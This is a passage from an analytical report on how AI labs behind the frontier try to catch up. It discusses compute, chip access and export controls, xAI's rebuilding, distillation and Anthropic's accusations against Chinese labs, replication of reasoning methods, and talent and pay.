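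Small shortfalls matter much less. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, a lag of less than three months if compute grows fivefold a year, and it had the best public model the following June. Google had about as much compute as OpenAI and still fell behind. Among labs with such similar amounts of compute, other factors evidently decide who is ahead.

### The argument from diminishing returns

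Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are more optimistic about poor labs. Their working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argues that a model trained on a fixed budget will eventually perform almost as well as one trained on an exponentially growing budget.

They start both models at $1,000 of training compute and raise the leader's budget 3.6-fold a year. They measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls with effective compute E along a curve of the form

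L = L₀ + a × E^(−b),

where L₀ is the part that no amount of compute can remove. The difference between follower and leader can never exceed a × E^(−b) for the follower. Better chips and algorithms reach everyone, so the follower's E keeps rising even though its budget does not, and this upper limit falls towards zero.

The table shows an illustrative example in which a tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and shared progress raises everyone's effective compute fourfold a year. Both models start at 100%.

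| Year | Leader's budget relative to follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 81% | 66% | 15 |
| 3 | 47 times | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 8 | 28,000 times | 18% | 4% | 14 |
| 10 | 366,000 times | 12% | 2% | 10 |

The difference between the two models grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the follower by a widening margin. By the end, it takes a much longer sample of text to tell the models apart.

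But the leader's loss also shrinks as a fraction of the follower's, from about four-fifths in year 1 to about a seventh in year 10. Whether the gap is closing depends on whether differences or ratios matter for the work. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that fails 2% of steps finishes the job two times in three, while a model that fails 12% finishes it one time in 13. Loss is not a failure rate, so this is only an analogy, but it shows why a small difference in accuracy per step can make a large difference in how often an agent finishes a job.

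The MIT researchers are also unsure whether their model holds when labs train on synthetic or adaptively chosen data, from which an AI system could learn skills that no human has. Much of today's reinforcement learning is at least close to that case. The researchers also exclude competitive settings, where a small advantage can decide the outcome.

Results from 2026 support the part of their argument about cheap models. In August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point less than a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52. Epoch AI had found in 2025 that frontier capabilities reach models small enough to run on a personal computer in less than a year.

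It does not show that poor labs are catching up with the leaders. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the same index that August, 11 points above the small Qwen. The average lag of open-weight models was not shrinking in early 2026 either. Some of the apparent convergence also disappeared when the tests got harder. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, two points below the top model. On a later version of the index it scores 31, ten points below the median of comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*.

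2026 is not a clean test either, because the best Chinese developers do not have fixed budgets. Epoch AI thinks the gap in training compute between China and the United States has grown, though not dramatically, and guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute has hardly changed. If so, the Chinese labs could have stayed within reach even without diminishing returns.

### How a late entrant gets chips

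A late entrant can build data centres, sign long contracts with companies that build them, rent existing capacity or design its own chips. Epoch estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves 28 points in that time, so a lab that starts its recovery by building a data centre needs other chips until it is finished.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, much of it through contracts signed years before the last chips arrive. Anthropic lists an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and another with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts that start to come online in 2027. It has also agreed to $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud and a $50 billion infrastructure investment with the data centre company Fluidstack. Anthropic still ran short of compute.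 The Substack writer taekim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow and would suffer for it. Second Thoughts observed that Anthropic had frequent outages and tightened its usage limits in the spring of 2026.

If one of the two leading labs could not get enough compute, a latecomer was in a worse position. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and still could not meet full demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The hourly price of a GPU, the type of chip that most labs use, rose about 30% during the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, began to rise sharply, according to Second Thoughts, so older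 chips were no longer the cheap source of compute they normally are for newcomers.

Epoch AI estimates that the five labs in the table above used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. The share left for others could shrink quickly. If two labs that together use 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A latecomer in 2029 might have to outbid the leaders for almost every chip. Paying for chips is a separate problem, though Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle for the leaders.

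Google avoids part of the queue by designing its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). That is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But Google began making TPUs about a decade ago, and a lab that started designing a chip today would not have it in time for its next model. Google also sells much of its capacity to others, including Anthropic.

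### Export controls

Chinese developers also face US export controls, which have limited China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker versions of its chips for the Chinese market, including the H800, which Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates. The H800 matches the H100 in peak speed but moves data more slowly, which makes it less effective for large training runs. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China as well in October 2023.

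Some compute reaches Chinese labs despite US export controls. Second Thoughts writes that smuggled chips fill many Chinese data centres, and Epoch AI notes that developers can also rent chips through the cloud. MiniMax gets all of its R&D compute from cloud services. China makes its own chips, but the most advanced ones depend on imported equipment that the controls also cover. The Chinese government also restricts the use of imported chips, forbidding companies to use them where domestic alternatives exist, even worse ones.

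Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls will simply encourage China to build its own chip industry. Second Thoughts answers that China has pursued that goal for years and would do so with or without controls. Both may be right about China's motive, but how soon it can build that industry matters more for the labs. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years but says the longer run is uncertain because it depends on smuggling, rental, policy and the pace of Chinese chipmaking. Tang Jie, whom Epoch describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has warned that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

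The controls have not kept Chinese models away from the frontier, as Kimi K3 showed in July. They may limit the use of models more than training. A lab needs many chips for a few months to train a model, but it needs chips all the time to serve it, and agents that work for hours multiply the demand. Second Thoughts judges that China has too few data centres to support the intensity of use now emerging in the United States. A Chinese lab could therefore match a frontier model but be unable to sell as much usage.

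### xAI: a test of whether compute is enough

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and tried to catch up mainly by building data centres faster than anyone else. Its first, Colossus, is in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports that xAI built the first major system in about 122 days and doubled it to around 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that Colossus 2 reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months.

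This briefly seemed to have worked in July 2025, when Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's Grok 4 first on its index, slightly ahead of its rivals, as Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest known run and over 100 times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1. But Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Transformer reported that some observers suspected it lacked algorithmic improvements other labs had made, and Epoch also thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. In terms of the formula, Grok 4's physical compute was very large but its efficiency was low.

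A record training run is also weak evidence of a lab's total compute. At the end of 2025 xAI had about a third as much compute as OpenAI. If compute grows fivefold a year, that shortfall equals almost eight months of growth. xAI probably had less compute left for the experiments that would have made its large runs efficient.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Tony Wu, a co-founder who led the reasoning team, announced his departure on February 10, and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day, reportedly amid tensions over demands for better models. By March 28 all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left, according to The Next Web (2026). Musk wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up".

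By May SpaceX had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, to Anthropic. Epoch AI put the rent for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 at up to $15 billion a year. Second Thoughts took the deal as a sign that xAI was too unimportant to use its own data centre. Musk said that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

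Musk's explanation looks better in light of what followed. On July 8, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, 16 points more than Grok 4.3. That put it fourth overall, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). It had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. SpaceXAI also trained it alongside Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had bought, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

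Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The gain over Grok 4.5 was five points, after adjusting for a rise of about two points in the firm's scores for older models between the two releases. Grok 4.6 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, over 60% less than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

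Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). It took more than five weeks, arriving on September 21 with a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests. It did best in electrical engineering (64.0% against 56.4%) and legal work, but scored 38.0% against 57.9% on terminal tasks that take many hours. SpaceXAI chose the tests, so they probably favor its model, and the results still don't support Musk's prediction, although Grok 4.7 was close to the frontier and good value.

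xAI had enormous clusters for almost two years before it had a model that stayed near the top. By the time it recovered, its main training site was far larger, with Colossus 2 now at an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the most of any known AI data centre. It also had a bigger model, new staff and Cursor's experience with coding. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes. The sequence rules out the simplest version of the compute theory, in which the lab that builds fastest wins, but fits a weaker version, in which a lab needs a great deal of compute and the knowledge to use it.

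SpaceX's AI business is now closer to a cloud provider than to an AI lab, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). Its revenue rose more than ninefold in the third quarter of 2026, to $7.6 billion, and most of that came from renting out compute. SpaceX's computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*, but that total includes what Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI rent. Anthropic's commitments could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, though it can cancel with 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. If it does, SpaceXAI will have to decide whether the chips are better used for its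 own models or rented to another customer.

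## Learning from the leaders: shared ideas, open models and distillation

Once one lab has found a method that works, others can often adopt it for far less money because they don't have to repeat every experiment that led to it. Economists call this a knowledge spillover.

Published papers are the most open channel. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model in enough detail for others to try it, including the learning rates, prompts and failed attempts. One failed attempt was to train a second model to grade each step of a solution. The researchers found it hard to define a step, and harder to tell whether one was correct. Anyone who reads the paper can avoid repeating at least some of this work.

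Open-weight models save a follower more than published research does, because they give it the result of an expensive pretraining run. A lab with no large model of its own can download Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama and start from there.

Knowing that something can be done also helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. OpenAI's release of o1 showed other labs that some version of reinforcement learning for reasoning worked, so they could spend heavily on it with less risk of getting nothing.

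Other labs can also learn from a leader's product, since anyone who can question a strong model can save its answers and train another model on them. Researchers who change employers carry knowledge both to and from the leaders.

### How long replication takes

| Original | Follow-up | Time between them | Follow-up's training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | about a tenth | level with o1 in maths, behind on factual questions |
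| DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months | about half | 80.3% against 90.2% |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and that OpenAI used 4 × 10²⁵ to train o1. It calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper. RoseTTAFold still came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. The percentages in the table measure how closely the predicted shapes matched the real ones in a 2020 competition.

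The four months between o1-preview and R1 could overstate or understate how long replication took. DeepSeek compared R1 with the fuller version of o1 from December 2024, which was only five weeks old when R1 came out. But DeepSeek had a head start. Earlier in 2024 its researchers had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. R1 may therefore be partly a case of two labs working on the same idea, with OpenAI finishing first.

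Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour is true, the idea spread quickly and most of the delay came afterwards, because Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025.

Chinese developers had taken 14 months to pass GPT-4. Doing so required a much larger pretraining run than they had done before, whereas R1 required a new kind of post-training on a model DeepSeek already had.

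### Distillation step by step

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. DeepSeek used R1 this way to teach smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason (Guo et al.).

1. They collected questions, mostly in maths and programming, whose answers they could check.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each question, including the reasoning that led to the answer.
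3. They discarded the wrong solutions and the hard-to-read ones. With some general writing and question answering, this left about 800,000 examples averaging 5,400 tokens, the word fragments that models process.
4. They trained each student on the whole set two or three times. At every position in a solution, the student predicts the next token, and training raises the probability it gives to the token that the teacher wrote.

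The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained the model underlying R1. Generating them took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $10,000.

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher model's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives one token a 70% chance and another 20%, the student learns both numbers at once. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so distillation by an outsider resembles DeepSeek's steps.

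The table shows the results for the four Qwen students. AIME is an American high-school maths competition, MATH is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
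| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

Scores fall as the student gets smaller, slightly on MATH and sharply on AIME. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at maths, but the two smallest were worse than GPT-4o at science. The training data probably explains part of this, since three-quarters of the examples were maths or code and only about 1% were questions in other sciences. DeepSeek also built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen already specialised in maths, so size is not the only difference between the students.

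DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could learn the same skills through reinforcement learning alone. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and also did better on every other test in the comparison.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a distilled one. It would need several orders of magnitude more on MATH and several times more on GPQA. This difference is a reason for caution, since a developer needs a model that is good at many things.

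The evidence on broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other techniques, so distillation alone accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5's to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time. But mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

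This is the thin evidence behind Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves several-fold compute but not tenfold.

### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleged that the labs went through resellers. One reseller allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

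The token counts in the table assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | What the lab allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
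| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | agentic coding, tool use |

Some of this goes beyond simple distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the scores for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would help a developer who cannot see a closed model's real reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

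MiniMax allegedly collected about 30 times as much data as DeepSeek used to train its distilled Qwen models, and Lambert thinks that much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At $25 per million tokens, roughly the list price of a top Claude model, the data would have cost at most about $3 million, or 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The 1.5 billion tokens DeepSeek allegedly collected are only about a third of what it used to train the Qwen models, too little to explain much of its progress.

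Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, payment patterns and account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, but its post describes this evidence without publishing it. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports export controls and argued that distillation had made them look less effective than they are. The exchange counts are evidence that the labs tried to copy Claude at scale, but they cannot support Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

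Several leading Chinese labs reject the view that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. This denial does not settle who ran the accounts. Before the accusations, Guo and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek did not deliberately pretrain on OpenAI's outputs, but that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), a Chinese business article, says that ByteDance's leaders have told staff the company does not distil.

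Distillation itself is ordinary practice, as Anthropic acknowledges, and labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over false accounts and broken terms of service, and it continued after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, listed distillation among seven kinds of misuse the company had disrupted, and one case involved its most capable class of models.

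### Why copying rarely closes the gap

Even a perfect copy of a leading model would arrive about three months late, because a new training run takes that long. In that time the frontier would have moved 3.5 ECI points at its long-run pace, or about seven at its pace from June to November 2026. A student model also tends to perform worse than its teacher. To go further, a lab needs its own reinforcement learning, along with the practice tasks and software to run it.

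Leaders can lengthen the delay by withholding a model. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, but the public could not use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9. For those three and a half months, nobody outside Anthropic and the selected organisations with early access could train on such a model's answers. Withholding a model costs its developer sales, though the developer may benefit from using it for its own research.

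Leaders also copy followers, and can run what they copy on far more chips. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That benefit is far too small to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Knowledge spreads more easily among firms in the same region, which favors the rich labs clustered around San Francisco.

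Followers copy narrow skills best. R1 matched o1 on AIME but answered only 30.1% of short factual questions correctly on SimpleQA, against o1's 47.0%. A similar split appeared in November 2026 between DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* (2026), an article in South Korea's OhmyNews, reports that the DeepSeek model scored 36.8 without tools, against Claude's 56.3, but 63.9 with search and code execution, against Claude's 63.6.

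A student model can learn to use a search engine from a modest number of examples, but broad knowledge requires a large model and extensive pretraining. A customer whose work allows searching may therefore notice little difference between the student and its teacher. Market incentives also push followers towards narrow skills. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many labs buy training data for the benchmarks they trail on, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best Claude and GPT models.

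### When a new method gives followers an opening

Copying an established method leaves a follower behind, but a change of method can give it a better chance. The economists Carlota Perez and Luc Soete made this argument about poorer countries in 1988. A mature industry is hard to enter because established firms have factories, skilled staff and years of experience. When a new technology appears, much of the relevant knowledge is still in public science and nobody has much experience, so entry is temporarily cheaper, which they called a window of opportunity.

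In a 2001 study, Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim found that Korean industries had caught up in different ways. Consumer electronics makers followed the leaders' path. Chip and car makers skipped some of its stages. Mobile phone makers took a new path by betting on CDMA, a digital standard, while established rivals were strong in analogue phones.

Reasoning models opened such a window, at least briefly. To make R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek took a pretrained model and had it write 16 answers to each maths or coding question. A program gave each answer a reward r, in the simplest case 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. GRPO then compared each answer with the others in its group:

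advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If four of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written solutions to imitate.

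A lab that had spent years collecting human-written examples gained little from them in post-training a model like R1. The computation was also cheap, at $294,000 by DeepSeek's estimate, which assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes pretraining the base model and the experiments that preceded the final run.

A newcomer needed a strong large base model to benefit from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers saw no meaningful gains on AIME when they tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion. DeepSeek could use the method because it had just finished a strong large model.

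The case fits the theory imperfectly, because OpenAI, the established leader, opened the window of opportunity. DeepSeek mostly skipped some stages of OpenAI's path rather than creating a new one. Catching up cheaply was also limited to tasks that a computer can check quickly. R1's rating in programming contests was 2029, against 1134 for V3, but on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs, it scored only 49.2% against V3's 42.0%. Guo and colleagues explain that the tests for such work took too long to run for reinforcement learning at scale. As the leaders moved on to agents that work for hours, their training shifted towards the most expensive kind.

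### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the success of its R1 model wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025 (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). In April 2026, DeepSeek previewed V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. IBTimes Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* reports that V4-Pro beat GPT-5.4 on contest programming, 3,206 to 3,168. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, it scored 67.9% against GPT-5.5's 82.7%.

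Moonshot took a more expensive route. It released Kimi K3 on July 16 with 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. Huxiu describes K3 as a bet on large-scale pretraining, a change from Moonshot's earlier reliance on distillation and reinforcement learning. Z.ai was instead spending more compute on post-training the same base model, and DeepSeek was working on efficient infrastructure and its own chips. Moonshot's change suggests that it had gotten about as much as it could from its earlier, cheaper method.

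Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, seemed at first to have caught the leaders. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to "weeks". Liu (2026) described new doubts about Silicon Valley's costly strategy in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, although analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising.

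The evidence was mixed. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that Moonshot left out tests of long documents and serious mathematics. K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

K3's lag depended on which index was used to measure it. On the Intelligence Index, which gives much of its weight to agents and coding, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On ECI, scaling01 used K3's early results on Epoch's tests to calculate a score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines from scaling01 showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic on the Intelligence Index in February 2027, but no Chinese model ever catching up on ECI.

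In the middle of the year, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese lab could reach first place on a major leaderboard and estimated the remaining gap at about one release cycle. In August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, GLM-5.3 tied Kimi K3 at 60 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.

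By late November the gap was very different. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the index, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of it, according to Tom's Hardware.

The change from three points to 18 overstates the fall, because Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index in between and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, including one for hallucination. But the American labs had also released much stronger models. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is close to the average gap of seven months since 2023, so the Chinese labs seem to have come unusually close in the summer and then returned to their normal distance.

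Chinese labs may now slip further. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through Asian data centres. It adds that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such restrictions. On this basis, it projects that the gap could reach nine months. If the gap does grow, it will be hard to say how much is due to the limits on distillation, because the chip rules tightened at about the same time.

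If one or two of these labs fell behind, China would still have others near the frontier. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including the food delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Many of these companies publish their weights, so they can build on each other's work, as can late entrants elsewhere.

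## Talent and organisation: how Meta rebuilt its laboratory

DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. None of the Llama 4 models that Meta released that April was a reasoning model, although Meta had plenty of chips and a large, well-known research staff. Meta spent the summer of 2025 trying to buy the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and apply it, which the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named absorptive capacity in 1990. They argued that a company's absorptive capacity depends largely on what its own people already know.

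### What researchers know that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but can't easily write down. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory got one to work from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

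AI research should be easier to pass on because its tools are mostly code, but labs keep most of their results private. OpenAI, for example, published little of what it learned from the experiments that took up much of its R&D compute. DeepSeek is an exception in that it published a list of its failed attempts. A researcher who changes employers can't legally take the code or the records but still remembers which ideas failed.

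Running a very large training job is another skill that labs mostly learn by doing, as Meta's history shows. In late 2021 its researchers began training OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, on 992 GPUs, and they later published their logbook. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the model's error shot up, they learned to go back to an earlier saved copy and make smaller adjustments at each step. By 2024 Meta was training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. That run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, but only three stoppages needed significant work by people. Meta's engineers had built much of what they knew into software, so the company keeps that knowledge when engineers leave.

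Judgement about what to scale is harder to put into software. An idea that loses in small-scale tests can win at larger scales. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the established method's remaining error by 30% and the new method's by 33%.

| Compute (relative) | Established method's error | New method's error | New method compared with established one |
|---|---|---|---|
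| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10% worse |
| 10 | 70 | 73.7 | 5% worse |
| 100 | 49 | 49.4 | 1% worse |
| 1,000 | 34.3 | 33.1 | 4% better |
| 10,000 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 8% better |

A team that tested both methods only at the three smallest sizes would find the established one ahead every time and might drop the new one. A more experienced team would notice the new method's disadvantage shrinking and pay for a larger test. The opposite mistake, scaling up a method whose advantage is about to disappear, costs more because the lab may find out only after a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Real results are also noisy, and labs have many ideas to test on the same chips, so they rely on people who have seen such comparisons before.

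### Pay, movement and retention

Few people have that experience, and in 2025 their pay rose to levels unusual even for the technology industry. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta's largest offers to researchers at rival labs were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That August, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed the description. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta in October.

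Only a small number of people received such offers. The Journal estimated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which is a better guide to normal pay at a leading lab.

Offers of $100 million can make financial sense. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute and a recruit makes that spending 1% more productive, the recruit is worth $100 million a year. At MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, the same improvement is worth $1.4 million, so rich labs can outbid poor ones for the same person. But a lab with no experienced people could gain far more than 1% from its first few. Experienced people were unusually valuable to Meta in 2025 because it had a huge budget and was using it badly.

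The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also estimated that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. These figures cover more than researchers, but they predate Meta's expensive hiring campaign and suggest that the company already had trouble keeping people.

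Large offers did not always keep researchers either. Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI within about a month. In January 2026 three co-founders of Thinking Machines also went back to OpenAI, their former employer, and by the end of March xAI had lost all of Musk's co-founders. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete clauses of up to a year to stop some of its British staff from joining rivals. AI research moves so fast that much of what those researchers knew would be out of date by the time they started their next job. California, where most American labs are based, does not enforce such clauses.

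Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2025 that his company would not match Meta's individual offers. He argued that it was unfair to pay one researcher ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to choose that person. Anthropic could keep that policy because most of its staff stayed. Meta had just released a disappointing model and had less to offer researchers besides money and chips.

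### Llama 4 and its benchmarks

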